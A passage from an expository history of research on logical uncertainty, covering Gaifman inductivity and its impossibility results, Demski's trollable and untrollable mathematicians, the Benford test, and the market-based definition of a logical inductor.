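This defeats the purpose of having probabilities. The twin prime conjecture, for example, would get 0 or 1 before anyone had examined any primes. P also can't be defined in the language of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements. If a formula True(x) did, the usual method of self-reference would give a statement L meaning "True does not hold of L", and L would be true exactly when it was not. Formulas of arithmetic can define every function that is computable in the limit, so P is not computable in the limit.

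Gaifman and Snir knew about this, and proposed to count P as definable if a formula gives its values on simple observational statements, such as "raven 50 is black". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this excludes the statements of arithmetic, which were the reason for having a rich language. They instead give up the Gaifman condition, along with the assumption of a fixed domain, which implies it. As a result, a reasoner can see a general statement hold in one case after another without ever becoming sure of it.

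### Certainty about universal statements only

The version of Gaifman inductivity on the 2016 list is weaker than the full equation because it covers only universal statements, such as "PA is consistent" or Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, does not count as universal, because no program can show by a finite search that a particular number has no larger pair.

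With this weaker requirement, the induction on quantifiers stops after the first step and Tarski's theorem no longer applies. Mercier and colleagues do not treat this case, but the program R can settle it using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. Although nobody can build one, PA can express claims about programs that use one.

Suppose P is coherent and gives 1 to every true universal statement, and suppose an ordinary program outputs guesses M_n(φ) that converge to P(φ).

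1. R uses the oracle to estimate P("R prints 1") to within 0.1. For N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it asks whether the guesses ever move more than 0.1 away from their value on day N. That is a question about whether a search program stops, so the oracle can answer it. Because the guesses converge, R eventually finds a day after which they never move that far, and takes that day's guess as its estimate.
2. R prints 0 if the estimate is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.
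3. P is certain of what R prints. R asked finitely many questions. Where the answer was "it stops", PA can prove it by running the program. Where the answer was "it never stops", the answer is a true universal statement, so P gives it 1. PA can work out R's output from these answers, and coherence passes the certainty on.
4. If R printed 0, then P("R prints 1") = 0. But the estimate was above 0.5, so the true value is above 0.4. If R printed 1, then P("R prints 1") = 1, but the estimate was at most 0.5, so the true value is at most 0.6. Either way there is a contradiction.

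So no P meets all three requirements. This failure is much milder than the one under the full Gaifman condition. If we add all the true universal statements to PA's axioms and repeat Feferman's construction, a program with a halting oracle can approximate the result.

| What P must satisfy | What can approximate P in the limit |
|---|---|
| Coherence | An ordinary program |
| Coherence, and certainty of every true universal statement | A program with a halting oracle, but no ordinary program |
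| Coherence, and the Gaifman condition for all statements | Nothing that a formula of arithmetic can define |

### Sawin and Demski's stronger result

A researcher who wants to keep Gaifman inductivity might try giving up most of coherence instead. Gaifman inductivity is easy to satisfy on its own, because a program can give every universal statement probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and then 0. It is harder to do this while also giving sensible probabilities to more complicated statements.

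At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski showed that if a computable method comes to believe every true universal statement and has some weak, plausible coherence properties, its limiting probabilities for some short, true statements of the form "for every x there is a y" are arbitrarily low. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

A statement about its own probability gives a short proof of this kind of result. Let G be the statement "for every k, there is a day after day k on which the probability of G is below 1/k".

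Suppose G is false. Then for some k, say 20, the probability of G is at least 1/20 on every day after day 20. This is a true universal statement that a program can check day by day, so the reasoner's belief in it approaches 1. The statement contradicts G, so the probability of G must approach 0. But that probability never falls below 1/20 after day 20, which is a contradiction, so G is true. Its probability therefore keeps falling below every 1/k. Since the probability converges, its limit must be 0, and the reasoner ends up certain that a true statement is false.

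This proof uses only one coherence condition, which is that if belief in A approaches 1 and PA proves that A contradicts B, then belief in B approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues present Sawin and Demski's theorem as a conflict between computable approximability, Gaifman inductivity, non-dogmatism and a very weak form of limit coherence. Non-dogmatism is on the list because G would have probability 0 even though it has no disproof.

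A strict reading of non-dogmatism contradicts Gaifman inductivity even without any mention of programs. On this reading, the probability of a statement that PA cannot prove must not even approach 1. PA cannot prove "PA is consistent", so the probability of that statement cannot approach 1. But the statement is true and universal, so Gaifman inductivity requires its probability to approach 1. Hutter and colleagues had already encountered a version of this conflict. A distribution cannot in general satisfy the Gaifman condition and also give a positive probability to every statement that holds in some model. They therefore required a positive probability only for statements that hold in a model without the kind of nameless elements that made belief stick at 2/3.

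Their distribution starts from a list of all the statements that hold in some model of this sort, with one such model chosen for each statement. The first model has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the ith 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the chosen models in which it holds. Every statement on the list therefore has a probability at least as large as the weight of the model chosen for it. The Gaifman condition also holds, because none of the chosen models has nameless elements.

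Hutter and colleagues knew that no program could compute the distribution exactly, since no program can decide which statements belong on the list. They sketched a way to extend the calculation step by step as new statements came up, but left open how to approximate the distribution. Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that no computable series of guesses converges to it, because it is coherent, satisfies the Gaifman condition, and gives every true statement of arithmetic a nonzero probability. The distribution can still serve as an account of ideal induction.

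### What the developers gave up

These theorems leave a choice about which requirement to drop, and each option costs something different.

Dropping computability would allow a distribution like Hutter's, but no algorithm could compute or even approximate it. Dropping limit coherence also has a serious drawback. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that a computable method that keeps even a weak form of coherence, and still learns every true universal statement, must come to fully disbelieve some true statements. Avoiding that would mean giving up even the rule that near-certainty in one statement should leave almost no belief in statements that contradict it.

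Garrabrant and colleagues dropped Gaifman inductivity and required full coherence only in the limit. Their algorithm is computable, coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic, so it can't also be Gaifman inductive. This affects only universal statements that are true but unprovable, because coherence in the limit already takes the probability of every theorem to 1. The standard example is "PA is consistent". A logical inductor may check proofs forever, find no contradiction, and still settle at a probability of 90% for this statement. It does, however, learn to expect no contradiction among proofs up to any computable length.

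This seems the right choice for a theory about reasoners with limited time. Most of the questions that motivated the work concern digits, primes and the outputs of programs, and PA can prove the answers. Someone mainly interested in how scientists come to believe general laws could reasonably choose differently. Hutter and colleagues, who had this interest, made the confirmation of general statements one of their requirements for a system of inductive reasoning.

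### An impossibility that rested on a hidden premise

An impossibility proof can depend on a premise that is hard to see. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* presented a result that looked as final as the ones above. It concerns a reasoner who has a single computable prior over mathematical statements and updates by Bayes' theorem each time someone shows her a proof. A "troll" who chooses which theorems to show her can push her belief in an unsettled statement up or down as far as he likes, without telling her anything false.

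The central proof is due mainly to Garrabrant. Let A be an unsettled statement. The troll looks for a theorem B that the reasoner thinks unlikely if A is true, with P(B given A) at most 1/2. There must be one. Otherwise, checking whether P(B given A) is above 1/2 would be a computable test that separates all theorems from all refutable statements, and no such test exists. Because B is a theorem, "A implies B" is a theorem too, and the troll shows her that. It rules out the cases where A is true and B is false, and leaves every case where A is false untouched. So

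new odds of A = old odds of A × P(B given A),

and the odds at least halve. If A starts at 50%, one theorem takes it to 33% or less, two take it to 20% or less, and ten take it to about 0.1% or less. Doing the same with "not A" drives the probability of A back up. If nobody ever proves or refutes A, the troll can keep this going forever and her belief never settles.

Real mathematicians sometimes update in the same direction. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Learning this might reasonably make someone less confident in the axiom.

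*No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, also by Garrabrant, shows that if a reasoner's probabilities conditional on a theory are coherent, under a natural definition, then some theory will make the reasoner certain of a statement that the theory does not prove. This proof also adds axioms one at a time and tracks the odds.

The trolling result seemed to show that a computable Bayesian could not be relied on to converge. But someone at MIRI remarked that the reasoner was ignoring where her information came from. A person who watches coloured balls come out of a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone is picking them at random or choosing which ones to show. The reasoner in the proof takes into account that "A implies B" is true, but not that it was the next thing she was shown.

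*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that does take this into account. The prior uses a fixed distribution μ that gives every statement positive probability. The reasoner imagines that nature draws statements from μ one at a time and announces them as true, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. Only contradictions that a truth table would reveal count, so a program can check for them. When the reasoner sees her nth proof, she updates on the fact that the proved statement was the nth one announced.

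The troll's method now fails. Suppose μ gives A a probability of 2% and "not A" a probability of 1%. Until the announced statements settle whether A is true, the next announcement has at least a 2% chance of being A and at least a 1% chance of being "not A". The reasoner's belief in A therefore stays between 2% and 99%, whatever the troll shows her.

Her beliefs also converge, and the limit does not depend on the order of the proofs. She is almost certain that everything she hears before nature announces A or "not A" will come from a particular finite set of statements. Once she has seen all the logical relations within that set that she will ever see, later theorems hardly affect her belief in A, because they mostly concern statements outside the set. If she eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

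Eisenstat's prior is computable to any desired accuracy, and it updates by Bayes' theorem. The trolling result does not apply to it, because that result assumes a reasoner updates only on the theorem itself, and Eisenstat's prior does not. The conflict with Gaifman inductivity still applies, because its proof makes no assumption about how a reasoner arrives at her beliefs.

It also doesn't make the reasoner very hard to manipulate. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (Demski, 2018) pointed out that the probabilities in μ add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred statements can have more than 1% each. For all but finitely many statements, the guaranteed limits on the reasoner's belief are wider than 1% to 99%, so a troll can still move her belief a long way. She also doesn't learn from encountering trolls, because she keeps expecting the next statement to be a random draw from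 μ. Demski still called logical induction "the gold standard" for logical uncertainty, and hoped further work on simple sampling processes like Eisenstat's would give them more of the properties researchers want.

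## Step three: turning requirements into tests and trying candidates

Dropping Gaifman inductivity removed one known conflict among the requirements, though no known method met all those that remained. There was already a method that was computably approximable and coherent in the limit, but none that also gave sensible probabilities before proofs were found. From June 2013 to January 2016, Garrabrant and a few others looked for one. They proposed candidates, searched for cases they got wrong, and used those cases to decide what to require of the next one.

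### Repairing sums that don't add up

Garrabrant started from a reasoner who gives two statements different probabilities, then discovers that they are equivalent and needs a rule for merging the two numbers. By December 2013 this had grown into a proposal that also covered other logical relations. In that proposal, the reasoner keeps finding sets of statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and shifts the probabilities until they do.

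The shift works on odds. Suppose the reasoner gives A, B and C a probability of 50% each, or odds of 1 to 1, and then learns that exactly one of them is true. She multiplies all three odds by the same factor, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the factor is 1/2, so the odds become 1 to 2 and each probability becomes 1/3. In the full version, every statement also has a weight, and statements with larger weights move less.

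The rule comes from a way of scoring probabilities. A true statement scores the base-2 logarithm of its probability, and a false one scores the logarithm of 1 minus its probability. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. At 50% each, A, B and C score −1 apiece, or −3 in total. At 1/3 each, the true one scores −1.585 and the two false ones −0.585 each, or −2.755 in total. The gain is the same whichever of the three is true, so the reasoner improves her score without having to guess which one it is.

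Garrabrant's *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* multiplies each statement's score by its weight and adds up the results. The total depends on which model of the axioms is the real one, so the paper proposes choosing the probabilities whose lowest total over all models is as high as possible. Exactly one assignment does this. It is coherent, because rescaling an incoherent assignment would raise the total by the same amount in every model. Garrabrant conjectured that repeated rescaling converges to this assignment, but had no proof.

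The proposal failed on a small example, which Garrabrant describes in *The Two-Update Problem: Monotonicity*. Let A and B be unrelated statements that carry almost all the weight. At first each gets about 1/2, and "both A and B" gets about 1/4. Then the reasoner adds "A or B" to her axioms, which rules out only the case where neither is true. Raising A and B well above 1/2 would improve her score if both are true but lower it if only one is, so the best worst case leaves them very near 1/2. Coherence now fixes the rest:

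P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) ≈ 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.

"A or B" is logically equivalent to "if neither is true, then both are". So the reasoner has learned an implication, and her belief in its conclusion, that both are true, has dropped from 25% to almost nothing. If anything, it should have risen to 1/3, because "A or B" rules out only the case where neither is true. Garrabrant and Demski had given up on the proposal by August 2014. Garrabrant's deciding reason was that another prior was known to avoid the mistake.

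### Building a theory out of random statements

The other prior was Demski's own, published in 2012. When Garrabrant described the rescaling proposal in December 2013, Demski, who happened to belong to the same local discussion group, thought it was either wrong or equivalent to that prior.

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski defines the probability of a statement as the chance that it ends up in a randomly built completion of the axioms. The process starts from the axioms and draws statements at random, with short ones more likely. It accepts each statement that is consistent with the axioms and the statements accepted so far. If this goes on forever, the accepted statements form a completion. This is Lindenbaum's construction, the standard way to build a completion, except that the statements come in a random order. The probabilities are coherent because they come from a distribution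 over completions.

The two proposals turned out to be different, though they can give similar probabilities. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and A has twice the weight of each of the others. If the process draws each statement and its negation equally often, Demski's prior gives A a probability of 37.5%, while Garrabrant's gives it about 39.7%.

Demski's prior does better on the example that ruled out the rescaling proposal. Suppose the draws are nearly always A, "not A", B or "not B", with equal chances. Without extra axioms, "both A and B" has probability 1/4. With "A or B" as an axiom, the probability is still 1/4, because the process reaches "both" only if it first draws A or B (chance 1/2) and then accepts the other one rather than its negation (chance 1/2).

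| How the reasoner takes in "A or B" | "Both" before | "Both" after |
|---|---|---|
| Updates by Bayes' theorem, ruling out "neither" | 25% | 33% |
| Adds it to the axioms of Demski's prior | 25% | 25% |
| Adds it to the axioms of Garrabrant's proposal | 25% | almost 0 |

Garrabrant proved that with Demski's prior, adding consequences of a statement to the axioms never makes that statement less probable. For example, adding "A or B" as an axiom can't make "A and B" less probable. For any given sequence of random draws, if the process would have accepted "A or B" without the axiom, adding it doesn't change the final theory. If the process would have rejected "A or B", it would have rejected "A and B" too, so the axiom can only help.

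The table also shows a problem that Demski's prior shares. Adding a statement to the axioms gives 25%, while updating on the same statement by Bayes' theorem gives 33%. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Demski reports that every prior he and Garrabrant had come up with took in proofs in a way that didn't look like a Bayesian update. Christiano had found a reason to worry about this. In his example, two reasoners with the same prior want to know whether ψ(x) holds for every x, and a machine checks one case after another, more slowly as x grows. The reasoner with little computing power learns from seeing the machine confirm the small cases, but the one with a lot has already proved those cases, so seeing them confirmed teaches her nothing. Unless her proofs raised her belief in the general statement as much as observing the cases would have, the extra computing power puts her at a disadvantage.

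An obvious solution is to start with a prior that has no logic built in and update by Bayes' theorem on every proof. Demski's *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* tries this, giving every statement probability 1/2 independently of the others. This reasoner is easy to troll, because its belief in φ can settle only at 0 or 1, and the order of the proofs can decide which. Fallenstein suggested starting from a mixture of programs with access to a halting oracle. That makes the Bayesian update work, but no ordinary program can approximate the result.

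An ordinary program can approximate Demski's prior by revising its choices as it finds contradictions. The approximation is coherent in the limit, but has almost no guarantees at any finite time.

### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed how to assign probability 1/10 to the claim that a sufficiently late digit of π has a given value. Their priors were little help with this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes Garrabrant as saying that the usual approach is to "change the question" by assuming logical omniscience and assigning probabilities only to statements that the axioms leave open, which excludes the digits of π because the axioms settle all of them.

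Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed that the Los Angeles group, which he and Demski had started that April, try to find an algorithm that passes what he called the Benford test. Benford's law, which holds for many collections of numbers, gives the frequency of the first digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. The law holds when numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up log₁₀(2), or 0.30103, of the distance from 1 to 10. The powers of 3 provably obey it.

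The test uses the statements "The first digit of the nth Ackermann number is a 1", where the Ackermann numbers are a sequence that grows extremely fast. The published version uses a similar sequence, 3↑ⁿ3, whose first value is 27 and whose second is 7,625,597,484,987. The third is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all. In the Benford paper, Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of this third number. All the numbers in the sequence are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 start with a 1, so someone who has to answer quickly can hardly do better than to give that probability. An algorithm with a fixed time limit for each statement passes if its probability for the nth statement approaches the exact value, log₁₀(2), as n grows.

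Anyone can pass by writing 0.30103 into the program. The general version of the test blocks this by asking for the right probability on every list of the same kind, which Garrabrant and colleagues call an irreducible pattern. A fast program must be able to recognise the statements on the list, and the axioms must settle every one of them. Finally, no fast program may be able to pick out a part of the list where the frequency of true statements is different. Let W be a program that picks statements from the list, let k(W) be its length in bits, and let r(m, W) be the fraction of true statements among the first m that it picks. The list is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some constant c, every W and every m ≥ 3,

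|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

If c · k(W) is 1, the frequency may be off by about 1.5 percentage points after 10,000 statements, and by 0.16 points after a million. The formula comes from a theorem about how far the results of repeated coin tosses stray from their average. If independent tosses of a biased coin decided which statements were true, the list would meet the definition with probability 1. The formula allows a larger error for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will pick an unusual subset by chance.

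The original Ackermann version shows why the subsets matter. When n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is also a power of 10, so its first digit is 1. A fast program can identify these cases, so Garrabrant's blog series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* sets the target at 100% when n is a power of 10 and at 30.1% otherwise.

### A candidate that linked its answers

For about six months, none of the group's attempts passed the test. Garrabrant wrote up one of them in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* because the reason it failed was "surprising and insightful". The algorithm in that paper adapts Solomonoff's method of prediction to a time limit. To guess whether the Nth statement is true, it first works out which of a much smaller number of early statements are true. It then samples random programs, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly gets all those early statements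 right, and uses that program's answer for the Nth statement.

The approach seems promising. Suppose a program does well on everything else but guesses badly on the Benford statements. Changing it to output "true" on those statements 30.1% of the time makes it slightly longer, but raises its chance of a perfect record by a factor that grows without limit as more of them appear. Programs with this change should therefore eventually outperform those without it. The algorithm also passes a weak form of the test, in which it has to predict only the Benford statements.

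On a mixed list of statements it probably fails. Write a(n) for the nth Ackermann number, and consider the statement "a(n) begins with a 1 exactly when a(a(n)) does". While both digits are out of reach, the right probability for this link is the chance that both begin with a 1 plus the chance that neither does:

0.301² + 0.699² ≈ 0.579.

Suppose the sampled programs get this right and output "true" for the link 57.9% of the time. Much later, they evaluate the statement that a(a(n)) begins with a 1. By then they have time to calculate the first digit of a(n). If it is a 1, a program that output "true" for the link must also output "true" for this statement, because otherwise one of its two answers is certainly wrong. The algorithm keeps only programs with perfect records, so the surviving programs give consistent answers. As a result, they output "true" for the statement about 57.9% of the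 time instead of 30.1%. If the first digit of a(n) is not a 1, they output "true" about 42.1% of the time.

Garrabrant had an argument for this when the list contained only these two kinds of statement, but no proof for the full list. He believed that any method that scores whole programs by how many answers they get right, and then samples them by score and simplicity, would fail the Benford test. In such a method, a program's answers on one subject affect how likely its answers on another are to be used, even when the subjects are unrelated.

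### The algorithm that passed

In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the general test. It looks for the right class of statements to compare the Nth statement with, rather than for one program that answers everything.

It considers the probabilities 0/N, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and for each of them, P, it goes through pairs of short programs X and Y. Each of these programs recognises a class of statements that includes the Nth. The algorithm looks at the earlier statements that belong to both classes. Say Q of them have already been settled by proof, and a fraction F of those are true. The penalty for P is then the larger of two numbers: the length of X in bits, and

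|F − P| · √Q / (k(Y) · √(log log Q)).

P is good if, for every Y, some X keeps the penalty low. The algorithm outputs the P with the lowest penalty when Y is chosen to maximize the penalty and X is then chosen to minimize it.

Let Z be the program that recognises the Benford statements. When P is 30.1%, choosing X = Z keeps the penalty low, since by assumption no Y can select part of the list with a noticeably different frequency. When P is 50%, choosing Y = Z eventually makes the penalty high for every short X, because the overlap still has about 30% true statements. If Z is 20 bits long, the second number is only about 0.7 after 10,000 settled statements, but about 59 after 100 million. Choosing a long X doesn't help, because its length also counts as a penalty. The algorithm therefore eventually rejects wrong probabilities without being given Benford's law.

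The algorithm was never meant for practical use. If every program gets time T to decide about a statement, the running time is of order T · N⁴ · log T, and for N = 1,000, N⁴ alone is a trillion. Garrabrant also found the algorithm ugly. While writing it up later in 2015, he noticed that the probability it assigned to a single statement might never settle, which was a more serious defect.

The algorithm assigns a probability to each statement on its list only once, so tracking its belief in ψ over time requires equivalent statements that come later in the list, such as "not not ψ" and "not not not not ψ". Their probabilities show how the belief changes as the algorithm gets more time. If ψ is provable, these versions form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the belief approaches 1; if ψ is refutable, it approaches 0. But an irreducible pattern contains only statements that the axioms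 prove or refute, so passing the test implies nothing about independent statements. The axioms here are those of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which leave open statements such as "ZFC is consistent". The Benford paper ends by asking whether any algorithm can pass the test and also converge to a coherent limit on every statement.

### Asking for both at once

Garrabrant changed the framework slightly so that the Benford algorithm and Demski's prior both fitted into it. He then set out to find a single algorithm that would do well on statements that look random, as the Benford algorithm did, and converge to a coherent limit, as Demski's prior did. He hoped that requiring both would also rule out methods as contrived as the one from March.

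In July 2015 he defined inductive coherence, the strengthening of limit coherence that tests the nth statement on day n, as a step towards that goal. Its three conditions have consequences that are not obvious. For example, at most one of the statements "The first run of a thousand 7s in π starts at position n" can be true. Now take the statements "A run of a thousand 7s in π starts at position n or earlier". Each implies the next, and for such lists inductive coherence requires the probability of the nth statement on day n to converge. The probability that the first run starts exactly at n is the difference between consecutive probabilities in this list, so the reasoner must make it approach 0, even if nobody can compute the digits in question.

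A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior is inductively coherent. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, the modified process draws random programs instead of single statements, and treats everything a program prints as a claim. It accepts all a program's claims if they are consistent with what it has already accepted, and otherwise discards them all.

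This lets the process accept an endless list of theorems all at once. Suppose a 20-bit program prints such a list. Each random draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of being that program, but the process makes about 2ⁿ draws on day n. On day 25 it makes over 33 million draws and almost certainly draws the program many times. Because the program prints only theorems, it can conflict only with claims that are inconsistent with the axioms. Given enough days, the process finds those inconsistencies and rejects the claims. From then on, the nth theorem has a probability near 1 on day n, even if its shortest proof is far too long to find.

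The consistency check also had to change. On day n, the process looks for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. It might therefore accept a set of claims that contradicts both φ and "not φ", because it has not yet found the longer proof that the set itself is contradictory. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" would then add up to less than 1. To prevent this, the modified check also rejects a set if short proofs show that it contradicts both φ and "not φ". The "polynomial time" limit applies to the program that writes out the list, while the reasoner may need exponential time or more each day.

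Inductive coherence ensured sensible relations between probabilities before any proof, but not sensible values for the probabilities themselves. For example, the three conditions don't require an algorithm to give 10% to "The 10^100th digit of π is a 7". Garrabrant and colleagues note this in their conclusion and add that it was not yet clear how to combine this work with the Benford test.

### Forecasters who may abstain

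In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It used sleeping experts, an idea from the branch of machine learning that studies how to combine many forecasts. A sleeping expert is a forecaster that can abstain on some days, so one that covers only leading digits can make forecasts for Benford statements and abstain on the rest. Judging each forecaster only on the questions it answers avoids the problem with the Solomonoff-style attempt, which required each program to be right about everything.

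In December Garrabrant made the test harder, to bring it closer to limit coherence, and the new algorithm failed it. In January 2016 he found an algorithm that passed, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another project, and the two began to write a paper. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a simplified problem in which real coin tosses replace unproved statements, so that the correct probabilities are not in doubt. The simplified problem still includes delayed feedback. Someone who predicts the outputs of ever larger computations has to wait longer and longer to find out whether each prediction was right.

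The usual way to judge a forecaster is by regret, which is how much worse it has done in total than its best competitor. This measure fails when forecasters wait longer and longer to learn the outcomes. Suppose they predict one fair coin toss once, a second toss ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and must finish all the predictions about a toss before seeing how it landed. The loss on each prediction is the squared error. A steady forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, which is the best possible prediction, and loses 0.25 every time. A gambler always gives heads a 100% chance and loses either 0 or 1.

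| Toss | Times predicted | Result | Steady forecaster's total loss | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 111 | all tails | 28 | 111 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | heads | 278 | 111 |
| Fifth | 10,000 | tails | 2,778 | 10,111 |
| Sixth | 100,000 | heads | 27,778 | 10,111 |

The latest toss always accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions, so one lucky toss outweighs all the gambler's earlier losses, and the lead keeps changing forever. If there is also a gambler who always says tails, no forecaster can get its average regret down to zero. Giving later predictions less weight solves this case, but the problem returns if the repetitions grow faster.

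Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters on only some of their predictions. After counting one prediction, it skips the rest until the outcome of that one is known, so each toss in the table counts only once. After six tosses the steady forecaster has lost 1.5 and the gambler 4, and in the long run the gambler loses twice as much per toss as the steady forecaster. EvOp compares every pair of forecasters this way and copies the one that does best in its worst comparison. Whenever one of the forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions on that part converge to that forecaster's.

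This is slow, because the counted predictions may be extremely far apart. Garrabrant and colleagues write of their limits on the time needed that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." EvOp also has no guarantee on parts of the sequence where the best available forecaster is merely good. The researchers had no reason to expect it to respect logical relations. It might give "this computation will halt and output 1" and the opposite claim probabilities whose sum is far from 1.

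### What made a good test

It is hard to show that a method has failed to give "reasonable probabilities to unproved statements", but the Benford test makes failure easy to define by requiring a probability of 30.1% on a particular list. Nobody can carry out the test by checking the answers, because the digits are infeasible to compute. An algorithm passes by proof, and the proof applies to the Ackermann numbers only on the assumption that their leading digits have no pattern a fast program could find. When a reader questioned this assumption, Garrabrant replied that anyone who doubted it could substitute another sequence they believed looked random.

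The test was also useful because existing methods could not pass it. Demski's prior was already coherent in the limit, so requiring only limit coherence would not have led anyone to look for a new method. For the same reason, Garrabrant gave little weight to the weak form of the Benford test and said that passing it was "not that impressive".

Some failures are more informative than others. A program with 0.30103 written into it fails on the next list, which shows only that the number was hard-coded. The failure of the Solomonoff-style algorithm was much more useful because it showed that perfect records across all subjects are the wrong thing to reward. Sleeping experts are a remedy suited to that problem. The gamblers in the coin example showed that even a forecaster who keeps to one subject can profit by making the same bet thousands of times before the outcome is known.

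At the end of January 2016, still no known algorithm had both properties. The inductively coherent algorithm had no guarantee on statements that look random, and the algorithms for the Benford tests had no guarantee of coherence. Garrabrant therefore had two quite different kinds of mistake to compare when he saw, in February, that a gambler could make money from either.

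## Step four: replacing separate requirements with one criterion

In February 2016, on a walk to work, Garrabrant saw that both properties could be described in terms of gambling. Suppose a method publishes its probabilities every day and has to accept bets at those odds. A gambler starts with a finite amount of money, sees each day's probabilities, and bets whenever he wants. If the method fails the Benford test, one type of gambler can win an unlimited amount of money from it over time. If it isn't coherent in the limit, another type can do the same. So a method that no such gambler can beat in this way must have both properties.

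Suppose a method keeps giving 50% to statements of the form "this number begins with a 1", on a list where 30.1% of them are true. The gambler sells a ticket on one of these statements for 50 cents and pays out $1 if it turns out to be true, so he gains 19.9 cents on average. He waits for a proof or disproof before selling the next ticket, so he never has more than one unsettled ticket, though the wait may be enormous. After 1,000 settled tickets he is about $199 ahead. He may have bad luck early on, but an irreducible pattern limits how far the frequency can differ from 30.1%, which limits his debt.

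The other type of gambler can profit without knowing how often anything is true. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and in the long run the method gives each of them 30% but gives "A or B" 70%. The gambler buys tickets on A and on B for 60 cents in total, and sells one on "A or B" for 70 cents. If he has to pay out on "A or B", one of his own tickets pays him the same amount, so he keeps the 10-cent difference either way, and he can repeat the trade the next day. He can also profit from probabilities that never settle. If a price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, he buys at 40 and sells at 60, making 20 cents each time.

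### Prices, worlds and traders

To turn this into a definition, Garrabrant and colleagues had to say exactly what counts as a price, a gambler and getting rich. A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists, in which every price is a fraction between 0 and 1. A share in a statement is a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. One can picture a person behind the market who must buy or sell any number of shares at the day's price. Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, described the result as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

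The deductive process's growing list of theorems determines what shares might be worth. Garrabrant and colleagues define these possible values using worlds, each of which labels every statement true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it labels every theorem listed so far true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This standard is low enough that a world in which the tenth digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until some listed theorem rules it out. The low standard is useful because a program can apply it to any finite set of statements using a truth table, whereas no program can tell in general whether a world agrees with every theorem of PA.

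Versions of the classical laws of probability differ similarly in which truths they give probability 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the weakest version gives it only to the truths of propositional logic, and stronger ones give it to all logical truths or even to all necessary truths. Plausible worlds follow the weakest version, and the deductive process has to supply everything else.

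A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that takes the prices through day n and gives the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many statements. A negative number means selling, and a trader may sell shares it doesn't own. The formulas use prices, fixed fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by a number close to zero. They are therefore continuous, and the proof that logical inductors exist relies on that continuity.

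For example, one strategy buys shares in φ in proportion to how much cheaper φ is than "not not φ", and sells the same number of shares in "not not φ". If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share in φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share in "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the strategy makes a cent without any information about φ.

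A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its formula for day n in time polynomial in n. The time limit applies to writing the formula, which then determines the trades from the actual prices.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader spends one day buying 4 shares in "1+1=2" at 90 cents and selling 3 shares in "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and 1 share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The net cost is $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. The trader's worth afterwards depends on the world.

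| Is 1+1=2? | Is Goldbach's conjecture true? | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | $4 − $1 = $3 | $0.53 |
| yes | no | $4 | $1.53 |
| no | yes | −$3 − $1 = −$4 | −$6.47 |
| no | no | −$3 | −$5.47 |

All four rows are plausible until the deductive process lists "1+1=2", and then only the top two remain plausible. From that day on, the trader is certainly ahead, even if Goldbach's conjecture is true and its bet against it was wrong.

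Let T₁, T₂ and so on be a trader's daily trades, including the cash paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the total value of the first n in world W. The trader's plausible net worths are all the numbers

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n.

The trader exploits the market if these numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is a logical inductor.

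### Two markets that can be exploited

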